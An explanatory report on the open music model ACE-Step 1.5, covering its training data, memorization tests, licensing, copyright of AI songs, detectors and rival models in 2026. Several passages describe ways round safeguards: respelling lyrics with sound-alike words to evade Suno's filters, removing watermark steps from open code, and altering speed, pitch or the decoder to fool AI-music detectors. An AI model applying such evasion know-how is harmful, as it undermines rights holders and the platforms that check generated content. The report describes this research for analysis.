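ACE-Step (2026) says on the XL version's model card that it trained the model on licensed music, royalty-free and public-domain music, and synthetic audio made from MIDI files, which store notes instead of sound. It gives the same list on the original version's card, where it also contrasts the model with "many models trained on ambiguous datasets" and calls its own training data legally compliant.

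AMD relayed a stronger claim at the launch, that the project had used only "royalty-free non copyrighted material". This contradicts the model card, because licensed music is copyrighted, as is most royalty-free music. "Royalty-free" means that users pay no fee for each use, not that nobody owns the track. AMD probably shortened the makers' list and so changed its meaning. ComfyUI's *ACE-Step 1.5 XL* repeats the list correctly.

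In their technical report, Gong and colleagues give the number of samples, 27 million, but no sources. The report therefore neither supports nor contradicts the model card. Even if the card is accurate, each kind of music leaves something open:

| Kind of music | Why the makers could use it | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | The owner gave permission | That the permission covers training an AI model |
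| Royalty-free | Standard terms allow many uses | That these terms, often written for videos and games, cover training |
| Public domain | The copyright has expired, or the owner gave it up | That this applies to the recording as well as the composition |
| Made from MIDI | The recording is new | That the notes don't come from a protected song |

Beethoven's sonatas are in the public domain, but a pianist's 2015 recording of them is not. A MIDI file can also contain the melody of a current hit.

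The size of the collection is another reason for caution. Schmahl, writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, describes four music databases that AI developers share. The largest lists 12.3 million YouTube tracks totaling 91 years, or about 800,000 hours. Pieces in the first ACE-Step's training set averaged a little over three minutes. At that length, 27 million samples would come to about 1.5 million hours, nearly twice the YouTube total. Licensing that many whole songs would take agreements with much of the music industry, and the makers name no licensor.

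The number is easier to believe if many samples are short excerpts or come from MIDI, since a program can render the same file with different instruments. But ordinary MIDI conversion produces no singing, so the songs with lyrics must come from real recordings, unless the team also used ACE Studio's singing program. The lyric databases the team used for the first version mostly cover released songs. This suggests that the first collection included more than stock music for videos, though it doesn't mean the music was unlicensed. Nothing links ACE-Step to the YouTube database.

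Even if the makers lacked permission for some of the music, the training may have been legal. In the US, AI developers argue that training is fair use. In the EU, most lawyers think an exception for text and data mining covers it, although some scholars disagree. The card's claim rests on the makers' word, but outsiders could check much of it if the makers published a list of licensors and the share of the collection each supplied.

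### The search for memorized songs

Outsiders can test whether a model reproduces songs it was trained on. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers run this test themselves, though YuE's did. Gong and colleagues report no such test for ACE-Step 1.5.

*Ghost in the Encoder* comes closest to an outside check. Its researchers collected the lyrics of 2,000 popular English-language songs, 20 by each of 100 artists, and had ACE-Step 1.5 set them to music without a caption, tempo or key. A program trained to recognise different versions of the same song then compared each result with the 2,000 original recordings and ranked the originals by similarity. The table shows how often the matching original ranked near the top.

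| Right original among the | Planner on | Planner off | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most similar | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 most similar | 21.0% | 13.1% | 5.0% |

With the planner on, the right original ranked in the top ten for about 110 songs, compared with ten expected by chance. The researchers listened informally to some of the best matches and heard similarities in the music and structure, though the voice or instruments were often different. They suggest that ACE-Step may be making covers of songs from its training data.

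This is possible, but the lyrics could also produce the match. A model that sings the same words, with the same line lengths and repeated choruses, will tend to make something closer to the original than to a random song. The planner also adds a caption, tempo and key that suit the words, which could bring the result even closer. Repeating the test with songs released after ACE-Step 1.5 would help separate the two explanations. If the model matched those songs equally often, memorization would not be needed to explain the matches.

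The same study found that a simple classifier could identify the artist of 34% of songs from the output of the network that processes the lyrics, compared with 1% by chance. It could identify the artist of 11% from the finished audio. These results don't prove that ACE-Step learned from the artists' recordings either. The researchers trained the classifier on other songs by the same artists, so it could learn to tell two songwriters apart even if ACE-Step had never been trained on their songs.

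The model's large training set probably makes copying less common. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* cites research showing that audio diffusion models memorize more when their training sets are smaller. Someone who uses a LoRA trained on only eight songs therefore has more reason to check for copied melodies than someone who runs the model as released.

### What the MIT licence covers

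The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. A company can build ACE-Step 1.5 into a paid product without asking the makers or paying them. The licence also gives the makers no rights to the songs people generate with it.

The MIT licence clearly covers the code, but its coverage of the weights is less certain, as a developer pointed out in *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo*. The standard MIT text grants rights in "the Software and associated documentation files", and the weights are in a separate repository with an MIT label but no licence file. Two code files there carry an Apache 2.0 notice. Adding a licence file would remove the doubt, though the practical risk seems small because the makers label the weights MIT and invite commercial use, which Apache 2.0 also allows.

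The licence can't give users rights that the makers don't have. If a generated chorus copies a protected melody, the melody's owner can object, whatever the licence allows. The licence's standard text also offers the software "as is" and excludes any warranty of noninfringement.

### "Commercial-ready", with a warning

ACE-Step's original model card includes a broad promise: "You can strictly use the generated music for commercial purposes." But in the project's documentation, Gong and colleagues warn of "unintentional copyright infringement due to stylistic similarity" and ask users to check that songs are original, disclose the use of AI, and get permission before adapting protected styles or material. They also disclaim responsibility for copyright violations.

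The two statements are compatible if "commercial-ready" means only that the makers won't object to users selling the songs. The term is not a guarantee for a film producer, for example, because the makers do not offer to pay if someone sues.

The warning about style is broader than US law requires. US copyright protects melodies, lyrics and recordings, but not a style such as synth-pop. The Copyright Act allows a new recording to imitate the sound of an existing one, provided it does not reuse the recording itself. A generated song can therefore sound like a famous band without infringing the copyright in the band's recordings, but it still can't copy the melody or lyrics of one of their songs. Infringement does not require intent, so a user who has never heard the original might still be liable.

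Checking whether a generated song is original is difficult without a list of the training music. Services that identify songs by their audio fingerprint mainly find copies of the same recording, so they may miss an existing melody sung in a new voice. A version-matching program like the one in *Ghost in the Encoder* works better, but it can only compare a song with recordings that someone has collected.

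Gong and colleagues write that anyone who uses ACE-Step agrees to these principles. The MIT licence contains no such condition, so they probably could not enforce the principles. The request to disclose AI use seems more like advice than a duty under the licence.

### Who owns an AI-made song

A user may be free to sell a song without being able to stop others from copying it. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in part 2 of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that copyright protects only what a human has created. In its view, prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to make them its authors. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change this, and neither does picking a favourite from several results, so a user who makes eight songs and keeps the best, as ComfyUI's developers advise, gains no copyright by doing so.

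If someone writes the lyrics of a ballad and ACE-Step composes and performs the rest, under the Office's approach the user owns the lyrics but not the melody or the accompaniment. Another musician could reuse the tune with different words. The Office accepts that a person's own work stays protected where it is still perceptible in the output, such as a melody they recorded and used ACE-Step to cover. Creative editing and arrangement can also qualify for protection, which the Office decides case by case. Anyone registering a song with the Office must disclose AI-generated parts that are more than trivial.

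Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, by contrast, assigns authorship of a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a song from ACE-Step, this would probably be the user. The protection lasts 50 years. The Act also gives the producer of a sound recording a separate right, which requires no creative contribution and so may cover an AI-made recording.

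However, courts have rarely applied the British rule on computer-generated works, and lawyers disagree about whether such a work can be original in the legal sense. In December 2024, the British government opened a consultation on proposals that included abolishing the rule. Users who want a song they can defend in both countries are better off writing as much of it as they can themselves and keeping their drafts as evidence.

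### No fees, and no one checking

AMD advertises that local users pay nothing per track, face no upload limits and keep their files on their own device. Keeping files local is an advantage for a songwriter with unreleased demos, because making a cover or an accompaniment through an online service means uploading the recording. Anyone who has downloaded ACE-Step 1.5 can also keep using it for as long as they have a computer that runs it, whereas Suno plans to retire its older models as it introduces v6.

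The same independence means that no company sees the requests, so none can refuse them. A user can load a famous singer's recording as the reference for a new song, or turn someone else's track into a cover. Gong and colleagues advertise "zero-shot timbre cloning", which means imitating the sound of a voice or instrument from a recording without further training. Their checklist for music models also includes knowledge of "artist references". Nobody seems to have measured how closely the public model imitates a particular singer from a reference clip.

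A LoRA can go further. Skelton's imitated one artist's voice as well as the style. Users can easily share such a file, and the model's makers cannot recall it. Leaving the timbre encoder out of the release would have made quick imitation harder but would not have prevented users from training LoRAs like this one.

US copyright law does not protect a voice, but some state laws do. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, prohibits unauthorised imitations of a person's voice. These laws also apply to people who run the model locally, but a singer has to discover the song and find out who made it before enforcing them.

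### Suno's agreements and filters

Suno has moved closer to the music industry since June 2024, when Universal, Sony and Warner sued both Suno and Udio for copying recordings to train their models. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* reports that Universal and Warner have since turned to licensing, while Sony is still suing both companies. Universal's agreement with Udio moves the service into a "walled garden" where songs are fingerprinted and filtered.

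Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), says in *Introducing v6* that the company developed its September models with partners including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Bonifacic (2026), in *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, says BMG also had a part in the training. Shulman does not list the training music or claim that Suno licensed all of it, but unlike ACE-Step's makers, he names companies that could publicly contradict him.

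Shulman says Suno also screens uploaded recordings and lyrics for unauthorised use, but he gives no details or error rates. He plans products built around individual artists, who could choose to take part and would be paid. ACE-Step has no equivalent, since its makers don't charge for songs generated locally or know how many are made.

Jaechul Roh and colleagues showed in 2025 that users could get past lyric filters like Suno's by replacing words with others that sound alike, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti". The song models still connected the sounds with the original songs. This work predates Suno's v6, and Suno may have improved its filter since. Even an imperfect filter stops people who upload a protected song without trying to hide it, but ACE-Step 1.5 has no such filter when run locally.

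### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden signal in a recording that software can detect. Neither the technical report nor the documentation for ACE-Step 1.5 mentions one. If the makers added it as a separate step after the decoder, a user could delete that step from the open code. Training the model to put the watermark into its latents would be harder to undo, though users could still try to remove it by further training.

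Streaming services therefore need detectors that recognise AI music by its sound, which most listeners can't do. In a test by the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 participants could not tell AI-made songs from human ones.

AI-music detectors trained on older models can miss almost all songs from ACE-Step 1.5. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on songs from early versions of Suno and Udio, then tested them on newer generators. SpecTTTra, a widely used detector, caught 81.8% of songs from the first ACE-Step but only 2.2% of those from version 1.5. The new autoencoder is a likely reason, because many detectors rely on traces that a particular decoder leaves in the sound. Han and colleagues' own detector, which also uses singing, audio effects and musical structure, caught 91.2% of the version 1.5 songs.

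Detectors perform much better with more recent training data. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) trained detectors on music from eleven other generators, then tested them on instrumental tracks from ACE-Step 1.5. The table shows the share of these tracks that each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% or 1% of human music.

| Detector | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
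|---|---|---|
| IncrementDET | 93.5% | 68.0% |
| SpecTTTra | 83.0% | 53.5% |

A false alarm flags a human musician's work as AI-generated. If a service received 50,000 human-made tracks a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 2,500 of them, and a 1% rate would flag 500. But at the 1% rate, even the better detector would miss about a third of ACE-Step's tracks.

ACE-Step 1.5 was much easier to recognise than the best commercial models. IncrementDET caught only 25.5% of Suno's tracks at a 5% false-alarm rate when it had not trained on Suno. Open weights also help detector developers, who can generate as many examples as they need. With just 25 tracks from ACE-Step 1.5, IncrementDET caught at least 97.5%. Han and colleagues used 50 examples to raise their detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed songs and false alarms, from 90.2 to 99.7.

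These tests used the model's normal output, which a user who wants to avoid detection can change. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that detectors with near-perfect accuracy on unaltered AI tracks fail after simple changes to speed or pitch. They designed a detector that tolerates such changes. Users of an open model can also retrain or replace its decoder, which could remove the traces a detector has learned. None of these studies tested ACE-Step 1.5 with a modified decoder.

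## March to December 2026: the larger version, rival open models and the makers' next model

ACE-Step 1.5's makers released a larger version, XL, on 2 April 2026. In the following months, other groups published open song models that plan the music in more detail. In November, the company behind ACE Studio launched a stronger model of its own as a paid service.

### The XL version

XL has a larger DiT, with more and wider layers. The lyric encoder stays the same size, and all three planners work with XL without modification.

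| | Original DiT | XL DiT |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 24 | 32 |
| Numbers per position | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Sets of attention weights per layer | 16 | 32 |
| Stated parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |

A layer's parameters grow roughly with the square of its width, so each XL layer has about 1.56 times as many as an original layer. With a third more layers, the total is 2.1 times the original, which fits the stated sizes. Each denoising step also takes about twice as much computation, and the three forms take as many steps as before.

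The makers list the XL weights as about 9 GB in their documentation but 18.8 GB on the model card for XL base. Both figures supposedly refer to bf16, which uses two bytes per number, but Hugging Face's summary on the model card page lists 5 billion parameters in F32, which uses four. At four bytes each, 18.8 GB holds 4.7 billion parameters, which would take 9.4 GB at two bytes each. So 18.8 GB is almost certainly the size of the download, and 9.4 GB is what the graphics card has to hold. The 0.7 billion parameters beyond the stated 4 billion are probably the encoders and other small networks in the same file.

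Memory needs depend on how much the program compresses or moves out of the way:

| VRAM | How XL runs |
|---|---|
| 12 GB | With 8-bit weights and offloading |
| 16 GB | With offloading |
| 20 GB | Without offloading |
| 24 GB | Without offloading, and with the largest planner |

The 20 GB threshold is reasonable. At two bytes per parameter, the XL DiT, the text encoder, the autoencoder and the 1.7-billion-parameter planner take up about 14 GB, which leaves almost 6 GB for intermediate results. With the largest planner, the total is about 19 GB. XL needs at least 12 GB, but the makers don't recommend it for a 12 GB card. They recommend the original model for cards up to 16 GB and list XL turbo as an option from 16 GB.

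It is unclear how much better XL sounds. Gong and colleagues promise "higher audio quality" but support this only with labels. They rate XL base as high, where the original base was medium, and XL SFT as very high, where the original was high. They rate turbo as "very high" in both sizes, so the variant that most people use did not improve on the makers' scale. However, on the model card for XL turbo, ACE-Step promises richer sound than the original turbo. Neither the documentation nor the model cards give a SongEval score, an error rate for lyrics or listening test results.

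A larger DiT should help most with detail in the sound, since the melody and structure still come from the same planner. Professional listeners had rated the original furthest below Suno v5 on the sound of the voice, so enlarging the DiT was a sensible choice. Anyone with a 20 GB graphics card can test this by giving both sizes the same audio codes and comparing the songs blind.

### Plugins, training tools and Mac programs

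Much of the work on ACE-Step 1.5 after its release went into making it easier to use. Musicians mostly record, arrange and mix tracks in a program called a digital audio workstation. ACE-Step 1.5 now has a plugin in VST3, a format that many workstations accept, so producers can use the model without leaving the program. The plugin is written in C++ and runs the networks through GGML, a library for running AI models on ordinary computers. It doesn't need the Python installation that caused early AMD users so much trouble.

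For training, Gong and colleagues direct advanced users to Side-Step, the independent toolkit that some people already preferred for graphics cards with little memory. Its "corrected timestep sampling" feature concerns the random noise levels used in training. The add-on learns best if these cover the levels that matter when the model generates music. If a trainer picks mostly very noisy examples, the add-on learns little about fine detail. Side-Step also measures how strongly different parts of the DiT respond to the user's songs, which can help the user decide where to put the add-on.

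Mac users got a package with everything already installed, as Windows users had at the launch. Its start scripts use MLX, a library from Apple for running neural networks on Apple chips. Independent developers have built more polished programs on the model, such as SongForge. The makers keep a list of community projects, including alternative interfaces, ComfyUI nodes and ways to run the model on rented computers.

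The permissive licence probably helped, because developers can sell what they build. Most of these tools also depend little on the size of the DiT, so users can benefit from them on a modest computer.

### LeVo 2 and MiniMax Music 3

Tencent and Tsinghua University developed LeVo 2, also called SongGeneration 2. According to gaga.art's *SongGeneration 2*, Tencent released the weights under that name on 1 March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *가사만 붙여넣으면 곡 완성…50만 시간 학습한 무료 AI가 수노 코앞까지 추격* (2026) dates the release of LeVo 2 to June. Both dates could be right if the paper came out three months after the weights. According to the Korean headline, the model was trained on 500,000 hours of music, five times as much as the first ACE-Step.

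LeVo 2 addresses a problem that YuE had left open. A model that uses the same tokens for voice and accompaniment coordinates them well but loses detail in each. Separate tokens preserve the detail but make the sequence longer and the song harder to plan. LeVo 2's language model therefore first writes mixed tokens as a plan, then predicts separate tokens for voice and accompaniment in parallel. A diffusion model turns the tokens into sound.

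gaga.art puts the memory requirement at 10 GB, or 16 GB if the user supplies a recording as an example. That is within reach of many gaming cards, though well above the minimum for ACE-Step 1.5. The site adds that developers pay no licence fee. A free licence can still restrict commercial use, so a company would need to read the terms before building a product on the model.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had previously kept its song models closed but released the weights of Music 3. *YuE2* tests both Music 3 and the earlier, closed Music 2.6, which MiniMax had recently been selling, on WildSongBench. The two models are almost equal in quality, with SongBench averages of 6.28 and 6.32 and the same SongEval average of 4.10. Music 3 sings the lyrics much more accurately, with 6.3% phoneme errors against 24.6%, but part of that difference comes from the test method, because only Music 3 benefited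 from four transcripts per song.

The table compares the open models on WildSongBench.

| Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | LeVo 2 | MiniMax Music 3 | YuE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SongBench average (1–10) | 6.01 | 6.32 | 6.28 | **6.73** |
| SongEval average (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.10 | **4.26** |
| AudioBox production quality (1–10) | 8.05 | **8.40** | 8.28 | 8.26 |
| Match with the request (0–5) | 4.58 | 3.95 | 4.44 | **4.68** |
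| Phoneme errors in the lyrics | 7.5% | 26.1% | **6.3%** | 8.4% |

ACE-Step 1.5 comes last on all three measures of quality and second on the other two. YuE2's developers ran the test, so the scores for YuE2 call for the most caution. The order of the other three models also depends on who is judging, since listeners in the *MusicSTAR* study rated ACE-Step 1.5 slightly above MiniMax Music 3.

### Qwen's melody plan

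In July, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), which describes a song model. ACE-Step's makers had used the team's language models for their planner. Like ACE-Step 1.5, Qwen-Music has a language model that composes and a diffusion transformer that renders the sound. The language model has 3 billion parameters and generates 25 tokens for each second of music, five times as many as ACE-Step's planner.

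Before these tokens, Qwen-Music can write a plan of the vocal melody. To create training examples, the team measured the pitch of the singing 50 times a second and replaced each group of eight values with its median. This leaves 6.25 values a second, enough to follow a tune but too few to capture vibrato. The plan stores relative pitches, so it doesn't reveal the original key or the singer's range. To make a cover, the program extracts this kind of melody from an existing recording, and the model writes new music around it.

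The team had professional raters compare Qwen-Music with five commercial models. It had also entered the model under the pseudonym "JazzCat" on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with singing, where it came third. The developer's test can therefore be compared with an independent one. The last column converts the leaderboard scores into expected win rates.

| Opponent | Wins for Qwen-Music in its makers' test | Expected from the leaderboard |
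|---|---|---|
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 66.7% | 54% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 59.1% | 53% |
| Mureka V8 | 58.3% | 47% |
| Suno v5 | 55.4% | 53% |
| Suno v5.5 | 50.3% | 42% |

The makers' result is better in every row, by as much as 13 percentage points, while the leaderboard's margin of error here is only about two points. Different songs and listeners could explain part of the gap, since the leaderboard covers songs in English. Still, the comparison is a reason to read other developers' listening tests cautiously, including the one that placed ACE-Step 1.5 between Suno v4.5 and v5.

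Qwen-Music seems to be closed, so home users cannot run it as they can ACE-Step 1.5. The Qwen team announces no weights in its abstract or introduction, and *YuE2* does not include the model among its public rivals. Qwen-Music's methods are published, though, and YuE2's developers borrowed its method for making tokens and built their own version of its two-part design for comparison.

### YuE2 writes a score first

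YuE2, the successor to YuE, came out in September 2026. Its lead researcher, Ruibin Yuan, is the chief scientist of ACE, the company behind ACE Studio. The model writes a score before it makes any sound. It uses ABC, a notation that stores music as plain text. Two bars of the ballad from the earlier examples might look like this (the notes are made up):

```
M:4/4
L:1/8
Q:1/4=75
K:Am
"Am" E2 A2 B2 c2 | "F" c4 A4 |
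```

The first four lines give the metre, the unit of note length (an eighth note), the tempo and the key. In the last line, the names in quotation marks are chords, the letters are notes and the numbers are their lengths. A musician who wants a darker second bar can replace "F" with "Dm" without changing the melody. ACE-Step's planner also writes down the tempo and key, but its melody is contained in audio codes that nobody can read or edit by hand.

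After the score, YuE2 generates 25 tokens per second with details that the score leaves out, and then a latent in the same format as ACE-Step 1.5's. The team trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music. The recordings came without scores, so the team built a separate model, SheetSage2, to transcribe them.

YuE2 does all this with one network of 3.58 billion parameters. In ACE-Step 1.5, the planner passes only its finished codes to a separately trained DiT. In YuE2, each of the 28 layers has one set of parameters for text and tokens and another for the latent, and the two share attention. The latent can therefore draw on everything the network has computed about the score, including information that the written symbols don't contain. The text and tokens can't attend to the latent, because they have to be finished first.

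The team trained both parts together by minimising

$$L = 0.25\,L_{\text{tokens}} + L_{\text{flow}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the next symbol, and the second is the ordinary flow-matching error. Some training examples left out the score, the tokens or both, so the finished model can work with or without a score.

This let the team run an experiment that ACE-Step's makers never published for their planner. They generated songs from the same prompts with the score switched on and off and had experts compare them blind. In 211 judgements of overall quality, experts preferred the songs with a score 49.3% of the time and those without 34.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Experts also preferred the melodies and chord progressions of the songs with a score.

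The experiment tests what a readable score adds to codes like ACE-Step's audio codes. Even without a score, YuE2 generated its 25 tokens a second, which do a similar job to those codes. The result therefore doesn't settle whether ACE-Step's planner improves its songs, but it suggests that ACE-Step's makers could get better compositions by having the planner write notes first.

In a second experiment, YuE2's developers compared their single network with a separate language model and DiT, the design ACE-Step uses. They trained the separate pair on the same amount of music and used the same kind of score. Experts preferred the single network in 53.4% of judgements and the pair in 35.6%, and found the two about equal at following the request. The developers built both systems and had an interest in the outcome, but they matched the sizes closely, with 3.4 billion parameters for the pair. The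 test did not measure the practical advantages of a separate planner, which ACE-Step's users can replace with a smaller one or switch off when memory is short.

ACE-Step 1.5 is also much faster than YuE2. YuE2 takes 71 seconds to generate 215 seconds of music on an RTX 4090, about three times playback speed. ACE-Step's makers report more than 24 times playback speed on the older RTX 3090. One reason is that YuE2 generates 5,375 tokens for a song of that length, plus the score, while ACE-Step's planner generates 1,075 codes. YuE2's weights are public, but the licence prohibits commercial use, so songwriters who want to sell their results have a strong reason to stay with ACE-Step.

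### Edits and covers

To test whether users could edit a song through its score, the team changed up to four bars of the first chorus and had YuE2 perform the whole song again. The model sang 84% of the altered melody notes at the right pitch, and the altered chords matched the score 80% of the time. Between 90% and 94% of the unedited melody and harmony stayed the same.

ACE-Step's repainting changes part of a recording and leaves the rest as it is. YuE2 regenerates the whole recording from the new score, so the voice or instruments may change. Repainting suits someone who likes a recording except for one line, and a score is more useful to someone still working on the composition.

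The gap between the two models was very large for covers. The team asked the models for covers in other styles of 948 songs that YuE2 had not been trained on. A program that recognises different versions of the same song then searched about 10,500 recordings for the closest match to each cover, excluding the recording that the model had been given. The table shows how often the closest match was another performance of the original song. SongEcho is a model designed specifically for covers.

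| Model | Right song found first | Match with the new style | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2 with the full score | **71.3%** | 0.38 | 8.04 |
| SongEcho | 48.4% | 0.37 | 6.86 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.17 | 6.92 |
| YuE2 with only lyrics and style | 0.3% | **0.47** | **8.19** |

In this test, ACE-Step 1.5 kept so little of the tune that the program could hardly ever recognise the song. It also matched the requested style worst, and its production quality was far lower than in the team's test of new songs, where it scored 8.05. This suggests that something went wrong beyond the loss of melody, because a model that simply made no use of the source recording should have followed the style better, as YuE2 did without a score.

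The team had close ties to ACE-Step's makers and used the model's own cover function, but may still have chosen a poor cover strength. The audio codes also hold so little information that the melody may be lost in a large change of style. Until someone repeats the test with several cover strengths, users should not count on the cover function to preserve a tune.

### Suno v6 and the limits of automatic scores

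Shulman introduced Suno v6 on 9 September as a family of three models. The main one, for paying subscribers, is meant to be precise and reliable, while other users may want something less predictable. *YuE2 · Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026), M-A-P's project page for its open model YuE2, presents the model's quality as competitive with both Suno v5 and v6. M-A-P's own listening test supports only half of the claim. The table below shows how experts compared each Suno version with YuE2's best of eight songs.

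| Suno version | Preferred Suno | Preferred YuE2 | Suno's SongBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 30.5% | 57.3% | 6.70 |
| v5 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 6.87 |
| v6 | 59.3% | 31.6% | 6.56 |

The experts liked each new version of Suno better than the last when each was compared with the same opponent. SongBench is a poor guide to which of the best models people prefer, because it ranks v6 below both older versions.

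### ACE Music v1

In mid-November 2026, ACE Music v1, a model from ACE-Step's makers, entered Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with singing in first place. Listeners' votes gave it 1160 points to Suno v6's 1144. DoNews reports that Suno v6 still led the instrumental leaderboard, with 1148 points. These standings are from 18 November and may have changed by December as more people voted.

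A lead of 16 points means that a listener would pick ACE Music v1 over Suno v6 about 52.3% of the time. Each rating is uncertain by about 18 points, so the difference between the two is uncertain by about 25, which is more than the lead. The two models are best regarded as tied. It would take about 1,800 direct comparisons to distinguish that win rate from an even split. DoNews, in an otherwise enthusiastic article, concedes that the win involved some luck.

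A tie with Suno's newest model is still a remarkable result for a company that began work on song models only in March 2025. ACE Music v1 is also far ahead of open models. It leads MiniMax Music 3, whose score is fixed at 1000, by 160 points, so listeners would prefer it in about 72% of comparisons. ACE-Step 1.5 is not on the board, but the other tests suggest it would score a little under 1000, which would put it at least 160 points behind its makers' commercial model.

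Like YuE2, ACE Music v1 writes an editable score and then turns it into audio. ACE calls the method "Symbolic CoT", after the chain-of-thought reasoning of language models. YuE2's researchers, led by ACE's chief scientist, had published the same idea two months earlier, although 量子位 describes it as ACE's original solution. The two models probably share much of their method, but it is unclear whether ACE Music v1 uses any of YuE2's code or weights.

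Because the score is text, a general AI model can write one too. ACE asked Anthropic's Claude for a medley of Chinese pop classics from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs, chose their choruses, put them in the same tempo and key and wrote an 88-bar score, from which ACE Music made a five-minute recording. The example shows how much control a score allows. Because the medley is an arrangement of other people's melodies, publishing one like it would require permission.

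量子位's reviewer found the singing more natural than Suno's, especially in a K-pop song, but thought songs in Chinese could still be better. The service usually produced two songs in under a minute. The leaderboard is much stronger evidence than this article, which gives one person's impressions and closely follows the company's account.

ACE sells the model as an online service. A free account gets 20 credits a day, enough for up to ten songs. Anyone who wants to download songs or use them commercially needs a plan that costs $9.90 a month, or $7.90 with annual payment, and covers up to 500 songs a month. Someone who uses the whole allowance pays about two cents a song. People who run ACE-Step 1.5 on their own computers can keep and sell as many songs as they generate.

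The weights of ACE Music v1 do not appear to be public. 量子位 lists the company's open projects as ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE, which its team helped build, and describes ACE Music only as a service. ACE does not appear to have promised to release the weights later or to have announced an open successor to ACE-Step 1.5.

### How ACE makes money

The company raised nearly $40 million in September 2026. Its investors include CCV, Shunwei Capital, Alphaist and the investment arm of an unnamed large technology company. In October, 硅星人 put its income at $2 million a month from 100,000 paying users, or $20 each. Most of this business seems to come from ACE Studio, the program for professional musicians, and the company reports a gross margin of about 90% on it. A product for the general public, miya.fm, was still in private testing. It writes songs that make fun of a person or a social media post.

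ACE also uses ACE Studio to collect training data that finished songs don't contain, such as which versions a producer rejected and which chords they changed. It records these choices with users' permission, and by October it had about 3 million editing histories and 500,000 examples of users choosing between two results. The company uses the data to train a model called ACEx, which may be the model later named ACE Music v1.

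ACEx takes about 30 seconds on an A100 to make a song of around four minutes. ACE-Step 1.5 needs less than two seconds, according to its makers, so ACEx takes at least fifteen times as long. A hosted service can use a slower model because it runs on data-centre cards and charges for the songs. The company says that making a song costs it about a fifth of what it costs Suno with v5.5, but it would have to estimate Suno's costs from outside.

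In this business, open models mainly bring attention. By November, ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE together had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code. 量子位 describes a growing group of developers around the models and says that investors came once the models were popular. At the top of the open project's documentation, Gong and colleagues also invite readers who want "a faster & more stable experience" to try acemusic.ai, where ACE now sells its new model. They still described the service there as "100% free", although users now have to pay to download songs.

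Open models bring ACE less data, because people who run ACE-Step at home don't send their edits back. They also compete somewhat with the paid service, and a free model as good as ACE Music v1 would compete far more. Guo told 硅星人 that the best strategy in AI music is for a company to build its own model, professional product and consumer product. He did not mention open weights. ACE could still release older or smaller models to keep developers interested, as MiniMax did with a model close to its previous commercial one. But it has already left a planned release, the version of turbo trained with reinforcement learning, out of its list.
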